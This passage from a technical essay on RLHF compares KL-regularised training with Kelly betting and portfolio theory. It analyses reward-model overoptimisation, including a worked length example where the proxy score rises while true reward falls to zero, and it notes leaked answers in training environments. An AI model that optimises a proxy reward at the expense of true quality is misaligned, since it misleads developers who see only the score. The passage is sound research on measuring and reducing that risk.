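On either view, Kelly's rule doesn't justify taking the logarithm of a learned reward. If the player stakes a fixed $1 on every flip, winnings add up instead of compounding. The average total gain is $50, and the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,000. Rewards for separate prompts also add up, since a bad answer to one user doesn't shrink the stake on the next. The loss formula still applies because it requires only a quadratic cost, whatever the reason for that cost.

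### The unit of reward

Measuring an investor's wealth in a different currency adds a constant to its logarithm, which doesn't change any of the investor's choices. An investor's β therefore has fixed reference points, such as 0 for Kelly betting and 1 for indifference to risk in money. With a learned reward, β has no such reference points, because doubling every score has the same effect on the trained policy as doubling β.

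The Bradley–Terry model settles part of the question, because it sets the unit of reward by how consistently annotators choose. If 73% of annotators prefer the better of two answers, the answers' scores differ by 1. If more careful annotators chose the better answer 90% of the time, the scores would differ by 2.2. At β = 1, training multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by 2.7 in the first case and by 9 in the second, although the answers are the same in both.

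Published values of β are hard to compare for the same reason. The reward models of Banerjee and colleagues score answers from 1 to 20, while *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If both scales covered the same range of quality, β = 1 on the first would be equivalent to β = 19 on the second.

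Transforming the score can change β even more. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026), a paper on training teams of language-model agents, points out that β = 1 applied to the logarithm of the score gives the same training rule as MaxRL. When β is applied directly to scores of 0 and 1, MaxRL is the limit as β goes to infinity. Relative entropy doesn't depend on the unit of reward, so it is better than β for comparing how hard two training runs optimized the reward.

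### Errors that grow as the policy moves

In the model of Lleo and Runggaldier, the investor's holdings don't affect the factors that drive returns, so a larger position doesn't make the estimated return less accurate. By contrast, training changes the answers that a reward model has to score, and a model that is nearly right about the reference policy's answers can be badly wrong about the new ones.

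*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the loss formula for general rewards. The loss is at most β times the reward model's average squared error on answers from a policy somewhere between the trained one and the best one. For normal distributions with linear rewards, the errors have the same spread under all these policies, which is why the portfolio formula holds exactly.

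Suppose a is an answer's length, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and the true reward is a − a²/8. The true reward rises with length up to a = 4 and falls beyond it. A linear reward model fitted to the reference policy's answers learns the score a and explains 97% of the variation in true reward. Training with this score moves the average of a to β.

| β | Rise in average proxy reward | Rise in average true reward |
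|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −2.5 |

The last column equals the growth rate of an investor who holds β times their wealth in an asset with an expected return of 1 and a variance of ¼. Growth is highest at the Kelly holding, β = 4, and falls to zero at twice that, β = 8. The developer is in a worse position than the investor, who can estimate the variance from prices even without holding the asset. The developer can learn little about the a² term from the reference policy's answers, and a linear model ignores that term anyway.

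If the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward, its estimate converges to the truth as comparisons accumulate, although *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that overoptimisation can still occur with any finite number of them. Hong and colleagues note that if the model is too simple, a bias remains even with unlimited data and no noise. They also note that the standard ways of bounding this bias don't transfer directly to problems with a relative-entropy penalty, and they derive new guarantees that require a limit on the error for every possible answer.

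Zhao and colleagues collect labels in two rounds, first on the reference policy's answers and then on those of a policy trained on the first round. If the first round covers the possible errors well enough and the model can represent the true reward, the number of second-round labels needed for a small loss ε grows in proportion to β/ε. Earlier analyses had given 1/ε². As in the investor's problem, halving the expected loss takes twice as much data. In the example with length, labels on the answers of a policy trained at β = 2 would lower the fitted slope from 1 to 0.5. Retraining from the reference policy would then raise the true reward by 2 instead of 0 at β = 8, but by 1.5 instead of 2 at β = 4.

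Banerjee and colleagues tested whether moving a policy further from the reference policy changes the risk that training leaves it no better than the reference by true reward. For normally distributed errors and small policy changes, they prove that the risk doesn't depend on this distance, because a longer step in the same direction enlarges the gain or loss without changing its sign. They then fine-tuned two language models using an ensemble of 20 reward models, and treated a separate reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. The table shows the measured chance of ending up worse than the reference policy.

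| Model and training score | Smallest allowed change (0.5) | Medium (2) | Largest (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary score | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B, score divided by variance | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary score | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, score minus 0.1 × variance | 27% | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, score divided by variance | 7% | 6% | 5% |

With the ordinary score, the risk more than doubled for both models, so the small-step result fails at practical distances. Errors that grow with distance could explain this, but there may be other causes. In a simulation where every option's error had a fixed variance, the risk still rose from 3.5% to 9.9% once the allowed change was large enough to push some options' probabilities to zero.

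The same table has the best evidence that a portfolio method can help. Subtracting a weighted average for the prompt from a score, then dividing by the score's variance, has the same form as the investor's rule of holding μ/σ². This method kept the risk for Qwen2.5-7B below 8% at every distance. Subtracting a multiple of the variance, as Hahami and colleagues recommend for normally distributed scores, made almost no difference at this setting, and in the simulations a multiple of 1 increased the risk. Hahami and colleagues tie the multiple to the relative-entropy penalty by default, though they acknowledge that the two "play distinct roles and need not coincide". The measured risk is only how often training fails, so it doesn't show which method gains most when training succeeds.

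### Losses that don't show in the score

An investor who overbets sees the account shrink, but in the example with length, the developer sees the score rise from 4 to 8 while the true gain falls from 2 to zero. The score may even measure the wrong thing from the start. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, whose golden touch also turned his food, water and daughter to gold.

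The risk of ruin mostly doesn't carry over from wealth to learned rewards. An investor who loses everything can't bet again, but a developer who notices a bad training run can restart from the saved reference policy. This protection works only if someone measures the true reward before the model causes harm, and a developer who sees only the proxy reward has no reason to check.

### Conditions for borrowing a result

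Different results about wealth require different things of a learned reward:

- The loss formula requires the spread of the reward model's errors to stay about the same from the reference policy to the trained one. Labels on the trained policy's answers can test this.
- The results about how much data is enough also require a reward model that can represent the true reward.
- Reading the loss as real harm requires a penalty that approximates a real cost of leaving the reference policy.
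- Carrying over a particular value of β requires a fixed unit of reward.
- Kelly's argument for maximising expected log wealth requires gains that compound.
- Correcting an overbet from experience requires regular measurements of the true reward.

Trading agents can meet most of these conditions because their reward can be log wealth itself. Zarov and colleagues train language-model agents in simulated markets with the same formula as RS-GRPO, using log returns as scores. Setting β to zero would give the Kelly objective, but an attempt that lost everything would then score minus infinity and overwhelm the rest of its group. They chose β = 0.2582, which keeps every attempt's advantage above −3.9 before a final rescaling and still ranks attempts almost as the Kelly objective does, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

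Zarov and colleagues describe this setting as a way to make agents more risk-averse. It does so relative to maximising average money, but it is slightly risk-seeking relative to Kelly. In the model with one asset and continuous trading, an investor with this β holds 1.35 times the Kelly amount and loses 12% of the achievable growth, even with a correct estimate of the return.

Simulated wealth is also only as reliable as the simulator. While training on their 147 environments, many of which don't involve trading, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. The faults included leaked answers and broken tasks.
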